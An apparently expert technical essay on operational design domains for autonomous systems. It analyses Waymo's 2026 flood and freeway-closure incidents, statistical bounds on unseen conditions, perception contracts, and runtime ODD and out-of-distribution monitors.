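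Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) for California doesn't mention floods. It covers all road types, all speed limits, all hours, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions", and the only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. Under ISO's rule that a broad attribute permits everything beneath it, a flooded road would arguably be inside the domain. Mercedes-Benz does exclude flooded highways, along with heavy smoke, dust and fog, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' list of approved domains (2025).

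The California document doesn't apply in Texas, but according to the recall report, Waymo's interim remedy was to change the system's "approved scope of operation" to exclude additional conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The flooded road in Texas was therefore very probably within that scope when the car reached it.

Waymo works with two domains. The public ODD is broad and stable, but the statement allows the company to impose tighter limits within it at certain times, near certain road features or in certain weather. Outsiders can't see these limits, so an insurer who takes S from the public document will include conditions that Waymo has stopped driving in, and won't know when the company starts driving in them again.

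The flood also shows a limit of any guarantee for a perception component. The car detected the water but failed in deciding what to do next, so a bound on detection errors could have held throughout. A developer who wants to bound the vehicle's behaviour has to count bad decisions as errors too.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into closed construction zones 13 times, on three dates. Waymo reported these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

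Six of the entries into construction zones were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking an adjacent closed lane. Waymo says the system may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first possibility is a clear case of interacting conditions, since the cones became a problem because of something else on the road.

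An earlier recall may be another example. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. Waymo also mentioned features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so a rule for those vehicles may have interfered with the rule for school buses.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May entries and began updating the software on 16 June. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

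On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) adds that the DMV acted because the entries had recurred despite earlier corrective measures.

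| Event in 2026 | Position in the declared ODD | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, San Antonio, April | Very probably inside Waymo's approved scope; California's ODD does not mention floods | The response: the car detected water but did not stop |
| Six closures, Phoenix, April | California's ODD includes freeways and does not mention closures, but does not apply in Arizona | Recognition of closure signs |
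| Seven entries, Bay Area, May | Freeways included, closures not mentioned | Priorities, recognition or both |
| Three entries, US 101, November | Freeways included, closures not mentioned | No published cause |
| Police traffic break, Highway 280, November | Freeways included, traffic breaks not mentioned | No published cause |

The condition was not on the list of exclusions in any of the California cases. The ODD in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed in January, has the same wording as the August statement, so neither recall led to a change in the text. The state's requirements partly explain the omissions, because the California DMV asks applicants to describe commonly occurring conditions in which their vehicles can't operate, and flash floods are not common.

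Waymo says the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and the recall report on the earlier 13 entries mentions none. Waymo's average record is also good. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Potter gives the same figure in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

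That record is consistent with the DMV's order, because a condition that makes up one encounter in 100,000 has almost no effect on an average, however badly the car handles it. Waymo also said in its January filing that its published crash comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets. A comparison limited to those streets would contain no evidence about freeway closures.

### Estimating how often something new turns up

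If a fleet has recorded n independent encounters and none was on a flooded road, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the share of encounters that occur on flooded roads. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also bounds the failure rate when no trial has failed. After 10,000 encounters without a flood, the bound is 0.03%.

The rule applies to a named condition, but engineers can extend it to unnamed ones by treating "not on our list" as a single condition. They fix the list of known conditions, then review 10,000 new encounters for any that the list doesn't describe. If they find none, unlisted conditions make up at most 0.03% of encounters, again with 95% confidence. The encounters must be new because a list compiled from the same recordings would already cover every encounter in them, so finding no exceptions would not show that unlisted conditions are rare.

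In practice, reviewers of a large and varied set of recordings will find oddities. The Good–Turing estimate makes use of them. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort the n encounters into types, and let N₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. Then

share of encounters whose type is not yet in the data ≈ N₁ / n

If 12 types occur once in 10,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.12%.

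This works because each recorded encounter can stand in for the next one the fleet will meet. If one encounter is removed from the data, its type is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example of that type, which is true of 12 encounters in 10,000. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by less than 1/n for n encounters, because the remaining data are one encounter short.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n, where N₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. With 12 types seen once and six seen twice, this is √24 / 10,000, or about 0.05 percentage points, and a one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.20%.

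In the four-cell example, the exposure caps bounded the average error at 0.605%. If the detector fails in every encounter of an unseen type, an unseen share of 0.12% raises the bound to 0.72%, and a share of 0.20% raises it to 0.80%. This calculation assumes that unseen types are as common in deployment as in the recordings.

### Many rare conditions

If one unlisted condition accounts for 0.1% of encounters, a fleet will meet it about ten times in 10,000 encounters, and engineers can deal with it. The problem is harder if that 0.1% is split among 1,000 conditions, each accounting for one encounter in a million.

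| Encounters so far | Conditions found, out of 1,000 | Share of encounters still unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.099% |
| 100,000 | 95 | 0.090% |
| 1,000,000 | 632 | 0.037% |

After 10,000 encounters the engineers have found and perhaps fixed ten conditions, but the chance of meeting an unseen one has hardly changed. The rule of three is useless if they apply it to each condition separately, because 1,000 bounds of 0.03% add up to 30%. The Good–Turing estimate is better. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once, about ten, by the 10,000 encounters, which gives the correct chance of roughly 0.1%. The estimate does not show what the unseen conditions are or how dangerous they might be.

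The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If engineers file every closure under "construction", that type will occur many times and add nothing to N₁. If they distinguish closed ramps from closed lanes, and closed lanes with an obstacle beside them from those without, some of these types will occur only once. With enough detail, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%. Wiesbrock's criterion for cells, a uniform failure rate, is a reasonable guide for types too, though engineers can't easily check it for a type they have seen only once.

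Someone also has to notice the unmodelled condition. The cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, so a search of the cars' own labels might have shown those drives as normal. Human reviewers can catch such cases, but they can't watch footage of every mile.

Encounters also come in clusters. Waymo's 13 entries happened on only three dates. When several cars pass the same unusual closure, its type is counted several times and drops out of N₁, even though the fleet has met only one such closure. This makes the estimate too low.

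An analyst can reduce this error by counting shifts instead of encounters. Suppose the 10,000 encounters come from 100 shifts. Twelve types occur in only one encounter, and eight more occur several times but within a single shift. Counting encounters gives 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%, or 0.12 unfamiliar encounters per shift. Counting shifts gives (12 + 8) / 100 = 0.2 new types per shift, about one every five shifts, and each new type may appear in several encounters.

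### When the deployment keeps changing

Both estimates assume that future encounters come from the same source as past ones, but robotaxi companies often change their service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the history of Waymo's domain in the state. The domain began as San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, further areas including San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California in November 2025. The November approval also permitted a new type of vehicle.

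Suppose an operator has recorded a million independent encounters in its existing cities without finding an unlisted condition. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003% on the rate of such conditions in those cities. If 5% of next year's encounters will be in a new city with no recordings, these data alone put no limit on the rate there, so the bound for the whole fleet rises to about 5%.

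Cities have a lot in common, so good performance in one is some evidence of good performance in another. Waymo's ODD statement says that experience has shown its technology to be "highly transferable to new environments", and that the company completes a validation process before it drives without a human in a new area. But a claim of similarity needs its own evidence, especially about rare conditions. Neither years of driving in a dry city nor a dry month in San Antonio would give much idea of how often a car in San Antonio meets flood water.

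After a software update, a count of the closure types a car has encountered remains largely valid, because how often the car encounters closures depends mainly on the roads and the route. But the new version may handle each type better or worse, so the record of successes and failures has to start again.

### What developers can do about unlisted conditions

The fastest remedy is to narrow the domain, which Waymo did on the day of the flood through weather-related controls and map changes. A car can't measure the depth of water on a road before it gets there, so the company excluded times and places where flooding was more likely. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The exclusions were apparently not enough, because about two weeks after the recall Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas over extreme weather and problems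 with cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026).

Regulators can also narrow a domain. Sierra Daily News reports that California's 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's locations, speeds, weather and fleet size. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because the road type is on the map. The ban removes the risk from freeway closures, but it also makes the remaining conditions a larger share of what cars encounter. If freeways accounted for 20% of encounters and the ban removes only those, each surface-street condition's share of the total becomes 1.25 times as large. If the freeway trips move to city streets, cars will also encounter those conditions more often.

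Adding an attribute to the ODD restricts the operator less than excluding a whole road type. If the ODD limits water depth, a flooded road becomes an outlier rather than novelty data, and the car can be designed to refuse it. This works only if the car can measure the attribute or obtain it from elsewhere. California DMV (2025) proposed a rule that would require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles can't drive themselves outside the disclosed domain. A manufacturer that excluded floods would then need a reliable way to recognise them, which may be a reason to declare the domain in broad terms.

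Conditions that have to stay in the domain also need tests. Splitting each of the four cells by whether there is a lane closure would create four new ones, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each new cell would take about 12,000 trials in total, all without a failure. A developer can do this for a few important attributes, but not for every item on a long checklist.

Developers can learn from field reports which attributes matter. The reports led Waymo to the two causes of the work-zone entries and to a software update within weeks. The November entries show that the update did not eliminate the problem. It is unclear whether the update reduced it, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 closures, the company would need about 3,000 independent closures without an entry. It can collect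 some of these safely, since Potter reports that it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards". Waymo can list situations involving construction zones and emergency vehicles and test the cars on them. No finite set of tests can prove that the cars will handle all other hazards, and field reports won't either if the remaining hazards are as numerous and rare as in the table above. Learning from field reports also requires a car to encounter each hazard first, and that car may be carrying passengers, although the one in San Antonio was empty.

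For hazards that remain unknown, the developer can add an explicit allowance to the bound, such as the 0.12% or 0.20% above. An insurer or regulator can then ask how the developer obtained the figure and check it against new recordings, although the allowance doesn't make the vehicle safer. Without an allowance, the developer is in effect claiming that the share of unlisted conditions is zero.

Large allowances for unlisted conditions are hard to reconcile with strict safety targets. BMW's blocked-lane example allowed 5 failures in 10 million encounters. If the vehicle always failed in unlisted conditions, they could occur in no more than 5 of every 10 million encounters. By the rule of three, testers would need 6 million independent encounters without an unlisted condition to show this. If the vehicle handled 90% of unlisted conditions safely, for instance by stopping, 600,000 encounters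 would be enough. Testers could estimate that percentage by keeping whole types of condition out of the training data and then testing the vehicle on them. However, they can only hold out conditions that somebody has already thought of, and the vehicle may do worse on the others.

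## Using the declared limits as an assumption that is checked in operation

A developer can combine the exposure caps, the tested error rates and an allowance for unmodelled conditions in a contract. In software engineering, a contract is a statement that a component will meet some requirement as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. For the four-cell detector, the assumptions could be:

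1. Every operating condition z lies in the permitted set S.
2. The exposures over a stated period stay within the caps.
3. Under each condition, the total variation distance between the test cases and the deployment cases is at most w.

The guarantee is then that the average error is at most

b = 0.605% + w

The worst average error rate under the caps is 0.605%, and shift within conditions can add at most w, so with w = 0.2%, b is 0.805%. A real contract would use upper confidence limits for the cells' error rates instead of the measured rates, and would hold only at that confidence level.

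The contract makes the ODD easier to use because the vehicle can check whether it is inside S as it drives, so the developer no longer has to predict that it will stay there. If an assumption fails, the detector may still work, but the contract no longer bounds its errors.

A safety engineer can use b without knowing how the detector works. If a fleet has a million encounters in the stated period, the expected number of errors is at most 8,050, whether or not the errors are independent. But b is an average, and a single trip may take place entirely on a rainy night. For a trip with 20 encounters, the engineer needs the error rate in the worst condition, 2.0% + 0.2% = 2.2%, and the chance of at least one error is at most 20 × 2.2% = 44%. Most errors don't cause a crash, so the risk of a crash is much lower than this. To estimate that risk better, the engineer has to work out which errors occur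 in which situations and how the vehicle responds to them.

### Perception contracts for automatic landing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, did this for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and angle. The perception contract assigns to each true state x of the aircraft a set M(x) of estimates. It has to meet two requirements:

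- **Conformance:** in the permitted environments, the estimate made at x always lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the aircraft stays in its approach corridor whichever estimates from M(x) the controller receives.

Together, conformance and correctness imply a safe landing approach. At each step until touchdown, the actual estimate is one the correctness proof allows, so the proof also covers the next state. A larger M(x), the set of estimates allowed in state x, makes conformance easier but correctness harder to prove.

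Their algorithm starts with a wide range of environments, learns M from samples and calculates every state the aircraft could reach. If any of these states are outside the corridor, the algorithm splits the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and tries again. It ends with either a counterexample or a set of environments in which it can prove that the landing is safe.

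The environments differed in ambient light, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.2, and in sun angle. After 12 rounds, the algorithm had found a provably safe set with an irregular shape. When the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, the set excluded ambient light of 0.95 to 1.1, close to the nominal level of 1.0, because glare made the runway too bright. At the same sun angles, it included much dimmer light, from 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the dimness. An ODD with separate limits for light and sun angle could not describe this set. All 30 simulated landings inside the set stayed in the corridor, while 8 of 10 outside it left the corridor.

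The proof assumes perfect conformance, but the contract covered only 92.4% of the sampled estimates. Li and colleagues had aimed for at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of one percentage point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this takes

n = ln(1/0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 34,500 samples

In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of the estimates met the contract, so an average of about 14 per landing fell outside it. The aircraft evidently tolerates some violations, but the proof doesn't cover them.

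Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes sense only if the deployment follows the same distribution as the samples. The 92.4% is an average over sampled positions and lighting, so an airline that lands more often near sunset could have a lower figure without leaving the approved environments.

### A bound for any order of conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses error probabilities instead of sets of permitted estimates. It treats each operating condition as a separate scenario that lasts for a fixed number of steps. Its main example is TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones.

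The method works as follows:

1. An expert lists the conditions and supplies a set of images for each.
2. For each condition and each true state of the aircraft, the analyst counts how often the network gives each possible estimate.
3. The analyst combines these frequencies with the controller and the aircraft's motion to form a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.
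4. From the chain, software calculates the probability of failure during the scenario from every starting state, and the probabilities of the final states if there is no failure.

Here failure means being more than 8 metres off the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. The analyst can join scenarios by using the final states of one as the starting states of the next. The table gives the highest failure probability over two 20-step scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

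| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled data for both scenarios | 30.7% |

The pooled figure comes from a single set of error frequencies for all images. It is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. The second and third rows have the same exposures, half bright and half dark, but different risks, probably because an aircraft that starts in the dark is often off-centre when the light returns. Caps on exposure limit the component's average error, but the risk to the whole system also depends on the order of the conditions.

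Operators usually can't predict that order, so Watson and colleagues prove a rule that covers every order. It needs a requirement on the aircraft's state that holds at the start of each scenario and, if the aircraft has not failed, holds again at the end. If the probability of failure during any one scenario is then at most ε, the aircraft gets through k scenarios with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Therefore

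P(failure within k scenarios) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For TaxiNet, they found a suitable requirement with ε = 0.306 for any mix of bright and dark scenarios. For bright scenarios alone, ε can be 0.01 if the aircraft starts in a good enough position.

| Number of scenarios | Bright only | Any order of bright and dark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 30.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 97.4% |

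Like the worst-condition error, the bound for any order depends on the worst condition and needs no exposure figures. A declared limit that removes that condition can therefore lower the bound a great deal, as excluding darkness does here. In a second example, a model racing car drove poorly round left turns. For any track made of left turns, right turns and straight segments, ε was 0.74, and it fell to 0.13 when left turns were excluded. Over four segments, this lowers the bound from 99.5% to 42.7%. The lower figure is still loose, as the exact calculation for four right turns from a good start gives 6.9%. Watson and colleagues say that the absolute numbers should be treated with caution because their models are highly simplified.

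They also assume that the condition and the aircraft's state completely determine the distribution of the network's estimates. In the terms of the contract, they set w to zero. A dirty lens or a new type of runway lamp would change the estimates even though the scenario would still be labelled "bright".

The chain also draws a new estimate independently at every step, so it can underestimate the risk when errors persist. Suppose 10% of estimates are wrong overall, and three wrong estimates in a row take an aircraft off the taxiway. The probability of this in any three steps is 0.1% if errors are independent, but 10% if all the errors come from smeared lenses that make every estimate wrong on 10% of the aircraft.

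*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a confidence interval. The method tracks every assessment of the vehicle's state that is consistent with these intervals and the vehicle's observations so far. It permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe under all of those assessments. Across four case studies, the method was safer than existing ones, although the version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

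Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of shift. A new controller may change how often the vehicle enters each state, but their model remains valid because the error probabilities for each state stay the same. "Deployment shift" changes those probabilities, and the guarantee then holds only if the new values still lie within the intervals. The intervals allow only for sampling error, as the usual finite-sample radius does. An analyst could widen every interval by w to allow for deployment shift, but this would block more actions.

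### Monitoring the declared limits

A vehicle can check some of these assumptions as it moves, while others require records or later analysis.

| Assumption | How an operator can check it |
|---|---|
| Limits on speed, altitude and position | Continuous measurement |
| Limits on rain, fog or cloud | Estimates from sensors, or data from a weather service |
| Exposure caps | A running count over the stated period |
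| Within-condition shift of at most w | Indirect signs such as blur, or later labelling of recordings |
| Error of at most b | Comparison with correct answers, which are usually available only later |

The German Aerospace Center flight-tested a monitor of this kind. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, consider an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. The tests used a drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people, and a neural network searched the camera images for the mannequins.

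The network's domain was smaller than the aircraft's. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, but the network was meant only for altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone could therefore leave the network's domain and still fly safely, as long as nobody relied on the network's output. A separate program checked each limit:

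- **Altitude:** the satellite position does not give the height above the ground, so the monitor subtracts the elevation on a terrain map.
- **Speed and camera angle:** the monitor compares data from the flight controller with fixed limits.
- **Position:** the monitor checks whether the drone is inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield.

The position limit also restricts what appears in the images. The network was easier to train over the plain surface of the airfield than over trees, streets and houses. No sensor directly measures how plain the background is, but position is easy to measure and is a good substitute on a known site.

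Over twelve flights the drone recorded 6,993 images, and the researchers labelled a random sample of 587. In the whole sample, 74% of the network's detections were correct and it found 51% of the mannequins. In the images from inside the domain, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. The declared limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones fairly well, although the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the domain. These figures measure the network's accuracy, not how often the monitor missed violations or raised false alarms.

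Engineers can generate much of such a monitor from the written ODD. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, convert limits from YAML into RTLola, a language for checking streams of data. At a site about 180 metres above sea level, the limits of 20 and 50 metres above ground become:

```
input alt: Float64
trigger alt < 200.0 "too low"
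trigger alt > 230.0 "too high"
```

The tool can also add warnings 5 metres inside each limit. A drone descending at 2 m/s would then have 2.5 seconds between the warning and the violation.

An engineer still has to match each name in the ODD to a name in the flight data by hand and convert the units where they differ. The flight software in this example recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level. A conversion mistake could produce the inliers that Kaakai and colleagues describe. Some declared parameters, such as cloudiness or whether the surroundings are urban, also have no sensor that measures them directly. If a sensor is missing or fails, the monitor can't establish that the vehicle is inside the domain, and the operator should not rely on the component.

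A monitor can also give a graded result. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) feeds measurements such as light, rain, fog and speed into a Bayesian network for a parking system. The network calculates how likely the object detector is to work correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. The paper also uses simulations to adjust the limits automatically, but some of the resulting rules conflict. In otherwise identical conditions, one rule places any speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. Automatically learned limits need checking before a vehicle uses them.

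Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, learn the monitor itself. They define the ODD as the conditions in which using the component does not endanger the system. The monitor uses a sequence of observations to predict whether the system is about to leave that domain. They search for cases where its prediction is wrong and use them to train it further. The approach needs no access to the component's internals, and it can find combinations of conditions that engineers did not list. Nesterini, Bartocci and Gambi (2025) build on this work with a method that explicitly minimises both missed violations and false alarms. But a learned monitor's error rates, like those of the component it monitors, depend on the conditions in which it was trained and tested.

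### When the monitor is wrong

Suppose a share q of encounters falls outside the domain and the monitor misses a share m of those. At worst, the component fails in every encounter the monitor misses, so

error ≤ b + q · m

If 1% of encounters are outside the domain and the monitor misses 5% of them, the extra term is 0.05 percentage points. For the four-cell detector, the bound rises from 0.805% to 0.855%.

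This calculation assumes that the vehicle responds safely to every alarm. In practice, pulling over or handing control to a person can also go wrong. If the response fails a share f of the time, and the monitor raises a false alarm in a share a of the encounters inside the domain, the bound grows by a further

f · [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a]

The table shows the effect of making the monitor more or less sensitive when q is 1% and f is 2%. All the figures are invented, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

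| Sensitivity | Exits missed | False alarms | Added by missed exits | Added by failed responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Medium | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Low | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The most sensitive monitor is the worst of the three because it triggers a risky response so often. Even at the medium setting, about 84% of alarms are false, since encounters inside the domain are 99 times as common as those outside it. A safer response, such as ignoring a detector while a drone hovers, would make a sensitive monitor more useful.

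To show with 95% confidence that m is below 5%, testers need about 60 independent exits from the domain without a miss. These exits must resemble those in deployment, because a rain sensor that passes 60 tests in ordinary showers may still fail in the spray behind a lorry. The developer also needs evidence for q. Without any, the developer can only safely assume that every encounter could be outside the domain, which raises the extra term from 0.05 to 5 percentage points.

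Using several monitors can reduce m. If three monitors each miss 5% of exits independently, a majority vote misses about 0.7%. But monitors that use the same camera are likely to fail together, as BMW's three sensors are when the same condition is difficult for all of them.

The term qm applies only to exits from the declared domain, so it does not cover conditions like the closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered in California.

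### Changes that the declared parameters do not reveal

An ODD monitor calculates its result from the declared parameters, so a within-condition shift cannot change that result, however accurate the sensors are.

For example, on the last flight of the German tests, the researchers covered the camera lens with three layers of transparent tape to blur the images. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, all well within the declared limits.

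To catch such problems, the researchers added an out-of-distribution monitor, which compares the data themselves with the training data. It calculated four numbers for each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the brightness is) and the share of pixels on sharp edges. The tape hardly changed the first three, but the share of edge pixels was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. The test covered only one kind of blur over one airfield, and other faults might not affect any of the four numbers.

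The monitor can also flag unusual combinations, such as a brightness and an edge score that are each common in the training images but rarely occur together. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes such correlations into account. They still have to choose a cutoff, and a stricter one improves the accuracy of the remaining detections but makes the network unavailable more often. Under EASA's guidance, the system should monitor both the range of its inputs and their distribution.

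Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector made for Europe to explain the difference between inputs outside the ODD and inputs outside what the model has learned. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may not have learned it because the training data contained too few examples. The detector may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how engineers configured the training. An ODD monitor can help with the Chinese sign, for instance by checking the vehicle's location, but only a check on the images or the model could reveal the other two problems.

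Such checks can miss a change in how often a condition occurs. In the wet autumn of the earlier example, rain became more common, but each rainy image looked like those in the tests, so a detector that examines one image at a time would find nothing unusual. An operator could notice the change by comparing a month of images with the test data, or more simply by counting rainy encounters.

A model can also make errors on familiar images. If it failed to learn a sign despite many training examples, comparing a new image of that sign with the training data would not reveal the problem. The model's confidence might be low in such cases, but confidence is unreliable, as shown by the detector that grew more confident in a wrong label as rain increased.

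The correct answer can also change while the images stay the same. If a government gives an existing road sign a new meaning, the old answer becomes wrong, but there is no change in the images to detect. This differs from covariate shift, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and correct answers intact. The causes they give include blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers expected, and software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius.

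Out-of-distribution detection can still reduce the allowance for within-condition shift. In the earlier example, an unrecorded condition that affected 5% of rainy-night inputs and always made the detector fail raised the bound from 0.605% to 1.34%. If a second monitor caught four-fifths of those inputs and the vehicle responded safely, the bound would be about 0.74%. The four-fifths figure is hard to justify, however, because developers can measure the detection rate only on blur, dirt and other known faults.

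### Adapting the vehicle outside its domain

When a monitor detects that a component has left its operational design domain, the usual response is to stop using the component or hand over control. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system recalculate its risks and change its behaviour instead. Its example is an autonomous ship that has to avoid two types of crewed vessel.

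Before deployment, engineers divide the ODD into situations, such as "no vessels of type A, a few of type B, and little time before a collision". Tests supply the probabilities of moving from each situation to another or to a failure. At sea, the system updates these probabilities from what it observes and calculates whether the ship still meets its safety requirements. If not, it blocks the most dangerous situation in the model, which in practice means stopping the ship before it enters that situation. It then recalculates and keeps blocking situations until the ship meets the requirements or the system reaches a limit on how many it can block.

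In a simplified simulation, the researchers created 20 cases by randomly changing the probabilities, each with at least one violated requirement. The method removed the violations in 14 of them. However, the requirements were only that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations be below 95% and that the probability of having too little time to react be below 99%. These thresholds are suitable for showing that the algorithm works but are far too high for a real ship.

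The method can respond to an undeclared condition, provided that condition changes how often known situations follow one another. For example, if other vessels brake harder than expected, dangerous encounters become more common and the estimated probabilities rise. But the system needs time to collect those observations, and a sudden hazard may cause an accident first. The guarantee also holds only within the model, where the software can block a situation by setting a probability to zero. At sea, another vessel may still create that situation whatever the autonomous ship does.

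Vázquez and colleagues allowed at most four blocked situations. All six unsolved cases involved the near-collision requirement, and in at least three of them the model predicted a near-collision with almost 100% probability. A ship in that position needs an emergency manoeuvre whose safety does not depend on the model.
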